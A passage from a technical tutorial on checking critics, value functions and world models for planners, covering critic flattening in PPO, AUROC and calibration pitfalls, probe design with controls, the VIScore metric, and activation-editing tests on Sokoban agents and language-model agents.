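Li, Yan and colleagues found that PPO critics for mathematical reasoning behave much like the flat function in the example. Here a state is the problem plus the solution written so far. The team estimated the chance of a correct answer at 19 intermediate points in individual solutions. This chance often jumped or dropped sharply between neighbouring points, but the critic's value barely moved. During training, the critic became better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, while a shrinking share of the variation in its values occurred within solutions.

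The training loss helps to explain this. Every point in a solution has the same training target, which is the final outcome $R$ (1 or 0). If the critic's values are $v_1,\dots,v_T$ with mean $\bar v$, its average squared error is

$$\frac1T\sum_t (v_t-R)^2=(\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_t (v_t-\bar v)^2 .$$

The last term penalises any change of value within the solution. With enough data, the loss is still lowest at the true values, because solutions that pass through the same state can end differently. In practice, the training data rarely contains the same long text twice, so the penalty can flatten the critic's predictions. Li, Yan and colleagues also trained critics on FrozenLake, a grid game with known true values, and the predictions became flatter and less accurate as the grid grew.

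The same algebra gives a useful diagnostic. Let $q_t$ be the Monte Carlo values along one solution and $\bar q$ their mean. Then

$$\frac1T\sum_t (v_t-q_t)^2=(\bar v-\bar q)^2+\frac1T\sum_t\big[(v_t-\bar v)-(q_t-\bar q)\big]^2 .$$

The first term on the right is large if the critic misjudges the solution as a whole, and the second is large if the critic misses the changes within the solution. Noise in the Monte Carlo values adds at most $1/(4K)$ to the second term, where $K$ is the number of continuations. This limit is 0.08 with three continuations and 0.001 with 256.

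The team's remedy is to train the critic at only three well-separated points in each solution, plus one near the end of long ones. The critic's squared error fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three points. The policy's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.6% to 45.6% for a four-billion-parameter model, and from 48.5% to 50.5% for an eight-billion-parameter one. But training at three randomly placed points gave the smaller model only 36.6%, although it restricts the penalty just as much, so the spacing of the points must matter as well as the penalty.

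A value function can have a high AUROC even if it can't distinguish good attempts at a problem from bad ones. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well a critic predicted from the first 256 tokens of a solution whether it would be correct. The AUROC was 0.958, mostly because the predictions reflected how hard each problem was. When they compared only attempts at the same problem, the AUROC was near chance at the start and reached 0.84 after 4,096 tokens. In robotics, comparing only episodes with the same start and goal similarly keeps easy starts from inflating the score.

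AUROC also doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the values. *Unlocking the Critic* compares nine checkpoints of one critic and finds that the best cut-off between correct and incorrect solutions ranges from 0.462 to 1.082. A probability can't exceed 1, so at least one checkpoint that ranked solutions well was far from calibrated. Anyone who uses a fixed threshold, for example to stop runs that look hopeless, has to refit it for each checkpoint.

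The same critic gave lower values to longer solutions, even among attempts at the same problem with the same outcome (correlation −0.43), so the pattern wasn't only due to long solutions being wrong more often. When the team rewarded a policy with the critic's raw final value, this bias made the policy stop reasoning. They removed the bias by fitting a correction for length and a threshold to 512 solutions with known outcomes. The critic then agreed with the answer checker on 93.4% of those solutions, though this figure is probably slightly too high because the same solutions were used for the fit.

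### Choosing a checkpoint from recordings

Robotics engineers would like to use recordings to decide which critic to deploy. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tried several ways of doing this for an arm that inserts a marker into a holder or places a nut on a peg. The arm's policy proposes several short action sequences, and the critic chooses one.

The team always kept some blocks of episodes out of the critic's training, which exposed overfitting. Between 125,000 and 150,000 training updates, one critic's AUROC rose to 1.000 on its training episodes but fell from 0.943 to 0.897 on one held-out block and from 0.910 to 0.862 on another. The intervals overlapped, but they kept the earlier checkpoint.

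These scores used the critic's values in the last quarter of each episode, when the outcome is often nearly settled. They measure how well the critic ranks states, but the robot needs it to rank actions. The team therefore also used the critic to score the policy's proposals and tested whether the highest score at each state predicted the episode's outcome. A critic could still do well on this test by recognising easy states, without choosing better actions in any of them, because the robot had executed only one sequence from each state.

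Fitted-Q evaluation, another method, trains a separate value function to estimate how well each policy would do. Across 16 earlier policies, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.54 with success on the robot. But among the six policies that had learned only by imitating human corrections, the correlation was −0.37, and the method often rated the critic's choices higher where robot trials showed almost no difference. For the nut task, Ankile and colleagues tested three critics on the robot, which succeeded in 36 of 50 attempts with each one. They ended up using recordings to spot critics that were getting worse and robot trials to measure performance.

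### Whether better values would help

A planner with an inaccurate value function may be limited by something else. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) tested this for policies that learn from a fixed set of recordings. They found that the method for turning values into a policy often mattered more than the method for learning the values. Policies also failed because they generalised poorly to states outside the recordings.

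Later results on distant goals suggest instead that the value function is the main problem. When Kang and colleagues replaced only the value function behind HIQL's upper policy, success rose from nearly 0% to over 80% on two sets of maze recordings. Ahn and colleagues gave a weaker argument for the same conclusion. They argued that policy training couldn't be HIQL's main problem because the same procedure had produced a good lower policy, but proposing a state 100 steps ahead is a different task from choosing the next action.

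The benchmark also includes a case that fits the 2024 finding. On a single-cube task, HIQL succeeded in 15% of episodes, while a method that learns its values the same way but uses a one-level policy succeeded in 53%. The policy limited performance on this task, unlike in the mazes, where the values did. An engineer can find out which one is limiting performance by changing either the values or the policy and keeping the other fixed.

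A value function that passes every test can also fail after the planner changes. *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2024) examines how well MuZero's learned model evaluates policies other than those that collected its training data. The model's estimates got worse the more a policy differed from the ones that collected the data, which limits how far planning with the model can improve on the existing policy.

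The ALFWorld results suggest that a critic can still rank actions the agent doesn't take, as long as the policy proposes them. CEM is a harder case, because it can sample sequences unlike anything in the recordings. Ankile and colleagues found that their critic helped little in early rounds and raised success only after the robot had gathered enough of its own attempts. The continuations therefore need to be repeated whenever the policy or the search changes, starting from states the new planner visits.

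## Training probes to see what the planner has encoded

A planning cost or value function can rank states badly because the latent state lacks something the plan depends on, such as the angle of a block, or because it contains that information in a form the cost hardly uses, as with the agent's position in Singh's TwoRoom models. A probe helps distinguish these cases. It is a small model that learns to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations while the network stays unchanged.

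### Training the probe

1. Choose a quantity that the plan needs and whose true value is known. On PushT, this could be the block's position and angle. The probe should predict an angle's sine and cosine, because 359° and 1° are almost the same direction.
2. Freeze the network, run recorded observations through it, and store each activation vector $z$ with its true value $y$.
3. Split the data by episode, or by task for a language model. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so a probe that trains on some frames of an episode can do well on the others just by recognising the episode.
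4. Fit a linear probe, $\hat y=w\cdot z+b$, with a penalty on large weights. Use part of the training data to choose the strength of the penalty.
5. Test the probe once on the episodes or tasks kept aside.
6. Repeat with a larger probe, such as a network with one hidden layer.

The usual score for a continuous quantity is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

where $\bar y$ is the average true value. A perfect probe scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. Suppose the true positions are 0, 10 and 20. Predictions of 1, 10 and 17 give an $R^2$ of 0.95, but predictions of 20, 10 and 0 give −3. A negative score on held-out data means that the pattern the probe learned in training does not carry over.

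$R^2$ also depends on how much the quantity varies. A typical error of 2 cm gives an $R^2$ of 0.99 if object positions have a standard deviation of 20 cm, but 0.75 if the standard deviation is 4 cm, so it helps to report the error in physical units too and compare it with the precision the task requires.

A language model can be probed at many layers and token positions. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe for each combination of layer and position among the last few tokens of the prompt. They chose the best probe on validation data and used the test data only once. Choosing it on the test data would have inflated the score.

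A larger probe can find information that a linear one misses, but it needs more data. For one coding model, with 458 training problems, Lugoloobi's linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.91, while a small neural network reached only 0.56.

### Controls

A high probe score means little without controls. The same probe trained on shuffled labels should give an $R^2$ of about zero or less, or an AUROC near 0.5. A higher score points to a mistake in the procedure. With recordings, swapping labels between whole episodes is a better control than shuffling single frames. If frames from one episode are in both the training and test sets, a flexible probe can recognise the episode and recover its swapped labels, which exposes a mistake that shuffling single frames would hide.

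Probing an untrained network of the same design shows how much of the probe's score is due to the planner's training. Even layers with random weights preserve much of the information in the input image, so a probe may be able to locate a moving dot from their activations. If the probe scores 0.95 on the trained network and 0.93 on the untrained one, the result is little evidence that training taught the network to track the dot.

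Probes on the raw input, such as pixels or word counts, show whether the quantity was already easy to read before the network processed the input. Probes on simple features, such as the time step or prompt length, test whether a shortcut could predict the quantity.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks to check probes for grammar in language models. A control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The network can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task. If a large probe does well on both, its real score may reflect its own capacity more than what the network has encoded. To make a control task for a maze planner, an engineer could divide the floor into cells and give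 each cell a random number as its label.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Internal Planning in Language Models* that a probe's loss depends on the scale and complexity of its target, so a lower loss for one quantity than for another does not mean that the network holds more information about it. $R^2$ corrects for scale but not for complexity.

### What a failed probe can show

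A low score doesn't prove that the information is missing. The network may hold it in a form the probe can't read, or in a layer the engineer didn't test. The recordings may also contain too little variation. In kitchen recordings, Masip and colleagues got a negative $R^2$ for a packet of cream cheese with all four of their world models. The robot moved the packet in few of the test recordings, so these scores are weak evidence about the encoders.

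A failed probe is more informative if the same probe works on another encoder. If it can read the block's angle from one encoder's latent states but not from another's, using the same recordings and split, the data and the procedure are probably fine. The second encoder has then either lost the angle or made it harder to read.

Applying a working probe to predicted latent states can also help locate a fault. If the probe reads the angle correctly from encoded pictures but not from predictions of the same moments, the predictor is the more likely cause. The predictor may have the angle wrong, or its outputs may be unlike the probe's training data.

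### Probes that succeed for the wrong reason

While a robot carries a bowl, the bowl is wherever the gripper is. A probe could therefore predict the bowl's position from the arm's, even if the encoder ignored the bowl. Masip's team removes this shortcut by first predicting the object's state $s$ from the agent's position $a$ alone, with a quadratic function $f$. A linear probe then predicts only what is left:

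$$r=s-f(a),\qquad \hat r=w\cdot z+b.$$

The $R^2$ for $r$ measures how well the probe predicts the part of the object's state that the agent's position doesn't explain. The correction isn't perfect, because a quadratic function may not capture everything about the object that can be inferred from the arm.

Like the mathematics critic whose AUROC mostly reflected problem difficulty, a probe that predicts whether a run will succeed may recognise a hard task without detecting anything about the run in progress. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, using language-model agents that attempted the same tasks repeatedly.

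In their example, an agent attempts two software tasks ten times each. It succeeds nine times on the first task and once on the second. A predictor that scores each run with its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Within either task its AUROC is 0.5, because all ten runs get the same score.

AUROC compares failed runs with successful ones in pairs. If $w$ is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same model on the same task, then

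$$A_{\text{pooled}}=w\,A_{\text{within}}+(1-w)\,A_{\text{between}}.$$

In the example, $w$ is 18%. In the large collections the team studied, it was below 0.1%, so the pooled figure barely reflected differences between attempts at the same task. On 80,036 runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, a predictor that used only the failure rate of the same model's other attempts at the task had a pooled AUROC of 0.945.

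Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then trained linear probes on the activations of two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each model had attempted each of 500 software tasks ten times. They replayed the runs up to the first, third, fifth or tenth turn, took activations from four layers, and split the data by task. The average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen.

The controls suggest that the procedure worked. A feature that contained the outcome scored 1.000, while noise and shuffled labels stayed near chance. Probes could also identify the software repository almost perfectly from the activations, so the activations held plenty of information about the task. But the probes found little about whether a particular attempt would succeed.

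The team also calculated how large an effect the Laguna test could have missed. With a standard error of 0.0193, a true AUROC of

$$0.5+2.80\times0.0193\approx0.554$$

would have produced a significant result four times in five. A weaker signal, such as 0.53, could easily have gone unnoticed. There may also be more to find later in a run, since predictors based on the agents' visible behaviour reached 0.656 within tasks when they had complete runs.

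The choice of when to probe can leak the outcome. If an engineer takes activations a quarter of the way through each run, the probe point depends on the run's final length, which nobody knows while the run is in progress. One published predictor had an AUROC of 0.630 at the quarter mark and 0.566 at a fixed turn that revealed about as much of the run. Final length alone had an AUROC of 0.614.

### Probes for expected success

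Sometimes an engineer wants to predict task difficulty, for example to decide which model should handle a problem. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained linear probes to predict a model's success rate from its activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. They measured success as the share of correct answers over repeated attempts, 50 for the smaller Qwen models and five for GPT-OSS-20B. On 2,975 competition problems, the probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the measured success of two Qwen mathematics models. Predictions based on the prompt's words reached 0.47, and those based on its length reached 0.27.

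For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation fell from 0.58 at low reasoning effort to 0.40 at high effort. In a second test, the probe predicted whether a majority vote over five answers would be correct. Its AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64, while the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. A small neural network still reached 0.76 at high effort, so Lugoloobi's team suggests that longer reasoning preserves the success signal but makes it harder to detect with a linear probe.

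The evidence for that explanation is weak. The AUROC figures average three test sets, one of which has only 30 problems. At high effort the model solved 28 of them, so a third of the average depends on how the probe ranked two failures. The drop in correlation was measured on far more problems, but the correlation for word-based predictions fell almost as much, from 0.42 to 0.25. Part of the drop may therefore come from the target, because when failures are rare, five attempts give little information about which problems are harder.

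Even so, a router that used the probes' estimates to choose among five model settings matched the best setting's 92% accuracy on the MATH benchmark at about 70% lower cost.

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for success estimates in a small part of the activations. They trained a two-layer network to predict success from one layer's activations, then removed the inputs with the smallest weights. The predictions were about as good with less than 1% of the inputs left. A few activations are therefore enough to predict success, but the others may hold the same information.

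When applied before the model began its answer, this probe had an average AUROC of 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks, compared with 0.62 for question length. For one model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length was the better predictor on both benchmarks.

Xu and colleagues trained a second probe to predict how much each paragraph changed the model's chance of success, which they estimated at each paragraph break by sampling continuations. The model then wrote four candidates for each next step, and the probe chose one. Accuracy on MATH500 averaged 72.3% over three models, compared with 66.1% when the choice was random. Task difficulty can't explain this gain because all four candidates continued the same partial solution, so the probe must have picked up differences between them. Xu's team used the number of inputs that worked best for the first probe and the layer that worked best for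 the second, which probably makes both results look slightly too good.

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, use a linear probe instead of a critic during reinforcement learning. Their method, POISE, needs a baseline for each prompt, the average reward the model can expect on it, so that training can favour answers that do better than this. The probe reads activations from the prompt and from one sampled answer, along with the model's uncertainty about each word. Because those activations may reveal whether the answer is correct, the training target for answer $i$ leaves out its own reward:

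$$\hat V_{-i}=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i} r_j .$$

If four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, the target is 1/3 for the first answer and 2/3 for the second.

When they train the language model, Choi and colleagues sample two answers per prompt and use a probe on the activations of each to predict the baseline for the other. If the probe used an answer's own activations, a correct answer could raise its own baseline and cancel part of its reward. On seven mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B averaged 50.1% after this training, but only 40.7% when each answer's baseline was predicted from its own activations. With a conventional critic it averaged 49.3%, so the probe's main advantage is that it takes far less compute to run.

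### Information about later steps

Researchers also want to know whether a language model has worked out later steps before it writes the first one. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues consider ordinary probes unreliable for this because a probe may compute the later steps itself, so they compress the activations into a small set of codes. They then measure how much knowing the codes for the prompt reduces uncertainty about the codes for later decisions, a quantity called mutual information.

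They trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model continued sentences from an artificial grammar, and the shared information fell to about a fifth by the tenth new word. In the other, the model had to find a path through a graph given as a list of links. In this task, the prompt's codes remained informative about later steps, and on short paths they shared more information with the second intermediate node than with the first.

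This alone isn't evidence of planning, because the prompt already contains the whole graph, but a comparison between paths is more convincing. Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy, with no shared nodes. When the model gave one correct path, the prompt's codes shared six to eight times as much information with the other correct path as with the decoy. On longer paths, the ratio was only 1.5 to 1.8. So the model seems to have partly separated correct paths from incorrect ones before answering.

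The method doesn't remove the original problem, because the codes come from another trained network. Ustaomeroglu's team uses the results only for comparisons. Showing that the model relies on this information requires interventions.

### Whether probe scores predict planning success

Probe scores could still help us choose between models, even though Singh's planner failed when a probe could read the position almost perfectly. Masip's team compared four world models using the object probe that corrects for the agent's position. The inverse-dynamics model learns to infer the action between two states, and SpecWM learns latent states that change smoothly over time. Of the other two, one uses SIGReg and the other uses DINO-WM's frozen image encoder. In the table, success on PushT is the average share of the target area that the block covered.

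| World model | LIBERO-Goal: object $R^2$ | LIBERO-Goal: success | PushT: block-angle $R^2$ | PushT: target covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inverse dynamics | 0.57 | 89.0% | 0.63 | 48% |
| DINO-WM | 0.45 | 81.5% | 0.78 | 53% |
| SpecWM | 0.42 | 66.0% | 0.54 | 71% |
| SIGReg | −0.61 | 6.8% | 0.97 | 82% |

On LIBERO-Goal, the models have the same order by probe score as by success, but a match among only four models is weak evidence. This match also depends on which network proposes the intermediate goals, since DINO-WM fell far behind SpecWM with the sampling network. On PushT, the best model also has the best probe score, but SpecWM has the lowest score and the second-best result.

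Masip and colleagues also measured how much the latent state changes when only the object moves, compared with when only the agent moves. This measure ranked the models in order of success on PushT but not on LIBERO-Goal, where SpecWM responded most to the objects but came third in success.

Moving an object by 4 cm changed SIGReg's latent state on LIBERO-Goal, though by only about 1% as much, in squared distance, as moving the arm by 4 cm. Their conclusion that the latent state carries no information about objects beyond what the arm reveals is therefore too strong. The information was probably too faint for the probe to recover.

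### VIScore

Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026), in *VIScore*, made a much larger comparison. They trained LeWorldModel and a variant with a different method for spreading out latent states, and saved a checkpoint after every pass through the data. They then compared several measures with planning success, including the $R^2$ of a probe for the task's physical state. Their own measure, VIScore, also covers the predictor and the search. It is the product of three factors, veracity ($V$), influence ($I$) and sobriety ($S$), each between 0 and 1:

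$$\text{VIScore}=V\cdot I\cdot S .$$

*Veracity* compares prediction error with the precision the task requires:

$$V=\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{d_{\text{tol}}}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma_{\text{roll}}}\right).$$

The error $\sigma_{\text{roll}}$ is the typical latent distance between the predicted and the real outcome after five blocks of actions. The tolerance $d_{\text{tol}}$ is the latent distance that corresponds to the largest miss that still counts as success, such as 16 pixels in TwoRoom. Wu's team sets it to the median latent distance between pairs of frames that differ by about that much. The error function, erf, turns the ratio into a number between 0 and 1. Veracity is 0.68 if the error is half the tolerance and 0.38 if the two are equal.

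*Influence* measures whether different actions lead to clearly different predictions. Wu's team makes small random changes to an expert's actions and records the covariance $\hat S$ of the predicted end points. They compare it with the covariance $\hat E_H$ of the predictor's errors:

$$m_{\text{emp}}=\tfrac12\log\det\!\big(I+\hat E_H^{-1}\hat S\big).$$

This quantity, called empowerment, grows when actions move the prediction by more than its usual error. In a one-dimensional latent space, empowerment is $\tfrac12\ln 4\approx0.69$ if actions cause three times as much variance as errors do. Above a certain level, more empowerment has little to do with success, so influence, $I=\min(m_{\text{emp}}/82,\,1)$, stops rising once empowerment reaches 82.

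*Sobriety* measures how easily a search can exploit the predictor's errors. At each of 64 points in expert recordings, the goal is set to the state that the expert's next actions reached. A small CEM search then looks for actions with a lower predicted cost than the expert's. Sobriety is $S=1-\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the share of points at which the search finds such actions. With a perfect predictor, the expert's actions would have a cost of zero, so the search could never find a lower one. Low sobriety is a warning of scoring failures, and the test closely resembles Jia and colleagues' known-solution test.

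Computing all three factors takes about seven seconds per checkpoint, while planning on 50 episodes takes at least 20 times as long. The table gives rank correlations with success across checkpoints from several tasks.

| Checkpoints | Number | Physical-state probe | Empowerment alone | VIScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| used to develop the score | 137 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| from other training runs | 103 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
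| from four other methods | 23 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| from a new maze task | 20 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The probe did worst on the methods that were not used to develop VIScore, where its correlation was 0.32 and VIScore's was 0.75. An engineer choosing between different kinds of world model would face this situation. Both figures are rough because they come from only 23 checkpoints. Even if the checkpoints were independent, the 95% ranges would be about −0.1 to 0.65 for the probe and 0.5 to 0.9 for VIScore.

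These correlations also pool three tasks, so a measure can score higher by tracking which task is easier, as a failure predictor can. Wu and colleagues had too few checkpoints from the other methods to calculate correlations within each task, but they did so for the 103 checkpoints from other training runs. VIScore's correlations on those checkpoints were 0.84 for PushT, 0.72 for Reacher and 0.83 for TwoRoom, compared with 0.38, 0.65 and 0.71 for the probe. Differences between tasks therefore don't fully explain VIScore's advantage on these checkpoints, though the advantage is small for Reacher.

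Multiplying the factors doesn't always help. Sobriety alone had a correlation of 0.89 on the development checkpoints and 0.88 on the maze, slightly higher than the full score's. Wu's team recommends reading the factors separately in a diagnosis, since each suggests a different fault. VIScore's correlation also depends on the search method. The pooled correlation was 0.81 when the planner used CEM but only 0.12 when it improved a single starting plan by gradient descent.

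VIScore failed on OGBench-Cube, where its correlation with success was −0.29, and Wu's team left the task out of all the pooled figures. They explain that success depends on whether the gripper closes on the cube, an all-or-nothing event that none of the three factors measures. Influence was at its maximum for every Cube checkpoint, so it couldn't distinguish between them. But the checkpoints' success rates also differed by no more than the measurement error, so there was almost nothing to predict. The −0.29 is therefore weak evidence that higher scores go with worse planning, and the gripper explanation remains untested.

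Noisy success rates also distort comparisons between planners. The usual protocol uses a single evaluation seed, which fixes one set of 50 start-goal pairs. With that seed, the new variant beat LeWorldModel in TwoRoom by 97% to 87%. With three new seeds, its lead shrank to 92% to 90%. On PushT goals 50 steps away, success rates fell with the new seeds from 62% to 48% for the variant and from 57% to 44% for LeWorldModel. Wu's team therefore used at least three seeds for every held-out checkpoint from its own training runs, and nine for those from other methods.

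## Testing whether the planner uses what a probe finds

A probe can show that a network's activations contain a piece of information, but not that the network's decisions depend on it. In language models writing rhyming couplets, Ma and Rui found information that a probe could decode but the models didn't use. If a planner has an explicit cost, an engineer can test for dependence by replacing that cost with the decoded quantity and planning with it, as Singh did. If there is no explicit cost to replace, the engineer has to edit the network's activations and observe how it behaves.

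Suppose the later layers of a network choose between two actions by the sign of $u\cdot h$, where $h$ is the activation vector and $u$ holds the weights those layers apply. A probe reads some quantity as $w\cdot h$. Adding $\alpha w$ to the activations raises the probe's reading by $\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$, but it changes the decision score by

$$\alpha\,(u\cdot w).$$

If $u$ and $w$ are perpendicular, the decision doesn't change at all, however accurate the probe is.

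If an edit along a probe's direction doesn't change the planner's decision, the network may ignore the quantity, or the edit may have gone in the wrong direction. Suppose the activations are $h=(q+n,\;n)$, where $q$ is the quantity of interest and $n$ is something unrelated. A probe recovers $q$ exactly by subtracting the second number from the first, so its direction is $w=(1,-1)$. But when $q$ itself rises by 1, the activations move by $(1,0)$. If the later layers add the two numbers, so that $u=(1,1)$, the decision score rises with $q$ but doesn't respond to an edit along $w$. A failed edit along a probe's direction is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one.

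### The intervention test

1. Choose states in which the network's normal behaviour is known, and write down what the edit should make it do instead. For example, the agent should take the longer of two routes.
2. Edit the activations the probe reads, so that its output changes to match.
3. Let the network continue, and count how often the predicted behaviour follows. A change that nobody predicted doesn't count.
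4. Repeat with random vectors of the same length, added at the same places and times.
5. Repeat the comparison at several strengths and in several layers.

Predicting the behaviour beforehand matters because a large edit can push the activations far from any that occurred in training. The network's behaviour may then change for reasons unrelated to the probe. Warning signs are erratic or invalid actions, and a success rate that rises and then falls as the edit gets stronger.

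Redundant copies cause the opposite error, making a plan the network uses look unused. If a network stores its plan in three places and follows the majority, changing only one copy has no effect. An engineer can look for surviving copies by training a fresh probe on the edited activations and on later layers.

### Redirecting a Sokoban agent

The network that Bush and colleagues studied has three recurrent layers, which each run three times per move. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the 8×8 board. The team used linear probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer can be one of the four directions or "never". The probes used only a square's own 32 numbers, and they did far better than the same probes applied to the raw board. Adding the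 surrounding squares' activations helped little, so the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

The team decoded whole plans by running the probes on every square and drawing an arrow for each predicted direction. The arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, although some had gaps. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they changed when the team added a wall that blocked them. When the agent had to wait five steps before moving, its decoded plans became better predictions of what it later did.

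For the intervention test, the team designed levels with a short and a long route. The routes were for the agent in half the levels and for a box in the other half. The team rotated and reflected the levels to get 200 of each kind. Without intervention, the agent chose the short route. At every step, the team added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added the vector for the required direction to the first square of the long route, until the agent or box had set off along it. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five trained probes and five random ones.

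| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe edit | Agent's route, random edit | Box's route, probe edit | Box's route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random edits worked surprisingly often. For the agent's route in layer 3, the standard deviation across the five random probes was 38 points, which is possible only if at least one of them succeeded in about two thirds of the levels. Apparently, some random edits to the short route are enough to make the agent avoid it. The result for the box's route in layer 3 is therefore the most convincing, because random edits almost never worked there.

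Edits of moderate strength succeeded most often. Editing more squares of the long route raised the success rate when the edits were weak but lowered it when they were strong. This would be expected if heavy editing produces activations unlike those the planner normally produces.

All these edits made the agent play worse. The team also tried edits meant to help, using 200 levels that the agent never solved unaided. On these levels, it pushed a box into the entrance of a corridor it still had to enter. Adding a plan to step into the corridor, or to push the box aside, let the agent solve levels it would otherwise have failed. Simply damaging the network would be much less likely to produce this improvement.

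The layer made a large difference. In layer 2, adding the agent's step worked well, but adding the box's push did no better than a random edit. In layer 3, the box's push worked much better than the agent's step. An engineer who had tested the box's push only in layer 2 would have wrongly concluded that the network doesn't use it.

### More precise edits for harder levels

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained another network of the same design and tested it on a standard set of hard levels, which usually can't be solved by pushing each box to the nearest target. They probed the same two directions, and the box probe predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

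Adding a fixed vector, as Bush and colleagues had done, was not enough to change the agent's behaviour on these levels. A fixed vector raises the probe's score for a direction by the same amount whatever the scores were before. If "right" scores 20 and "up" scores 2, adding 5 to "up" leaves "right" well ahead. Taufeeque's team instead made the smallest change that brings the chosen direction's score up to a set level $\alpha$. For a probe with weights $p$, this is

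$$h'=h+\frac{\max(0,\;\alpha-p\cdot h)}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,p .$$

They also set the scores of the other directions to zero. Another reason their test was harder than Bush's is that they tried to change one move at an arbitrary point in a level and left the rest of the stored plan as it was. Bush's edits covered the whole short route in levels that already had an alternative route.

| What the probe reads | Average success of edits | Best-case success |
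|---|---|---|
| direction a box will move | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| direction the agent will move | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| which box moves next | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| which target fills next | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The average covers all the alternative directions. The best case counts a success if any of the three alternatives worked without trapping a box. The team added this measure because edits often failed when the new push would have made the level unsolvable, which is reasonable because a good planner should reject such a push. But a random edit would also get three chances, so the 82.5% needs a random control scored the same way.

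Once the edits stopped, the agent usually returned to a better plan. The team suspects that the old plan survived on the squares they had not edited, and that its conflict with the edits also explains some of the failures.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on the same network, found many copies of the plan. The team inspected all 96 of the network's channels, each of which holds one number per square, and found that 59 stored future moves, including between three and six for each direction in which a box can move. They then stopped chosen channels from carrying information from one step to the next. Doing this to all 59 lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing it to the 37 channels that did not store moves lowered the share by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for an equal number chosen at random from the 59.

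Editing the channels directly changed the agent's action in 86.3% of cases for box moves and 53.2% for agent moves, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% at best for the probe edits. The probe edits therefore gave far too low an estimate of how much the network uses its plan for the agent. Even 53.2% may be too low, because this plan matters only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was pushing one.

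The highest score, 99.7%, came from editing four channels that pass the next action to the output. This is weak evidence of planning, since an edit so close to the output would change the action in almost any network.

### Language models that choose the worse action

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked whether language-model agents choose badly because they misjudge their options or because they fail to act on a correct judgement. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B on two tasks. In Grid, the agent crosses a 5×5 map to reach a goal. It sees only the four neighbouring cells, but the prompt lists everything it has seen so far. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent has to buy a product that matches an instruction, and it earns a reward between 0 and 1. The agents often got stuck alternating between two actions, as the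 7B model did in 81% of its Grid runs.

The probes predicted the value of each available action from activations recorded before the model had written anything. In Grid, the value is minus the length of the shortest path to the goal after the move, counting unseen cells as free. A linear probe predicted this value for all four moves from the activations at the last token of the prompt. In WebShop, the team estimated the value of clicking on a product by averaging the reward over 40 continuations. A linear classifier then picked the better of two products from the difference between their activations.

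The team compared the probe's favourite action with the one the model preferred in the same state. The table gives percentages of states.

| Task | Model | Both right | Only probe right | Only model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Qwen 7B | 39.6 | 58.3 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Grid | GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2 | 37.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Grid | Qwen 32B | 64.0 | 34.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| WebShop | Qwen 7B | 40.4 | 43.9 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
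| WebShop | GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5 | 39.8 | 12.7 | 5.0 |
| WebShop | Qwen 32B | 40.4 | 39.8 | 9.5 | 10.3 |

So in at least a third of states, the probe could identify the better action from the activations while the model preferred a worse one. Luo and colleagues call this *value-policy dissociation*. The WebShop figures probably include many unimportant errors, because a pair of products counts even if the two estimated rewards barely differ.

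They then edited the activations and measured how much the model's preference shifted towards the action the probe favoured. The smallest edits that changed the probe's reading by the intended amount had little effect in any layer. Larger edits in the same direction worked in some layers but not consistently across tasks.

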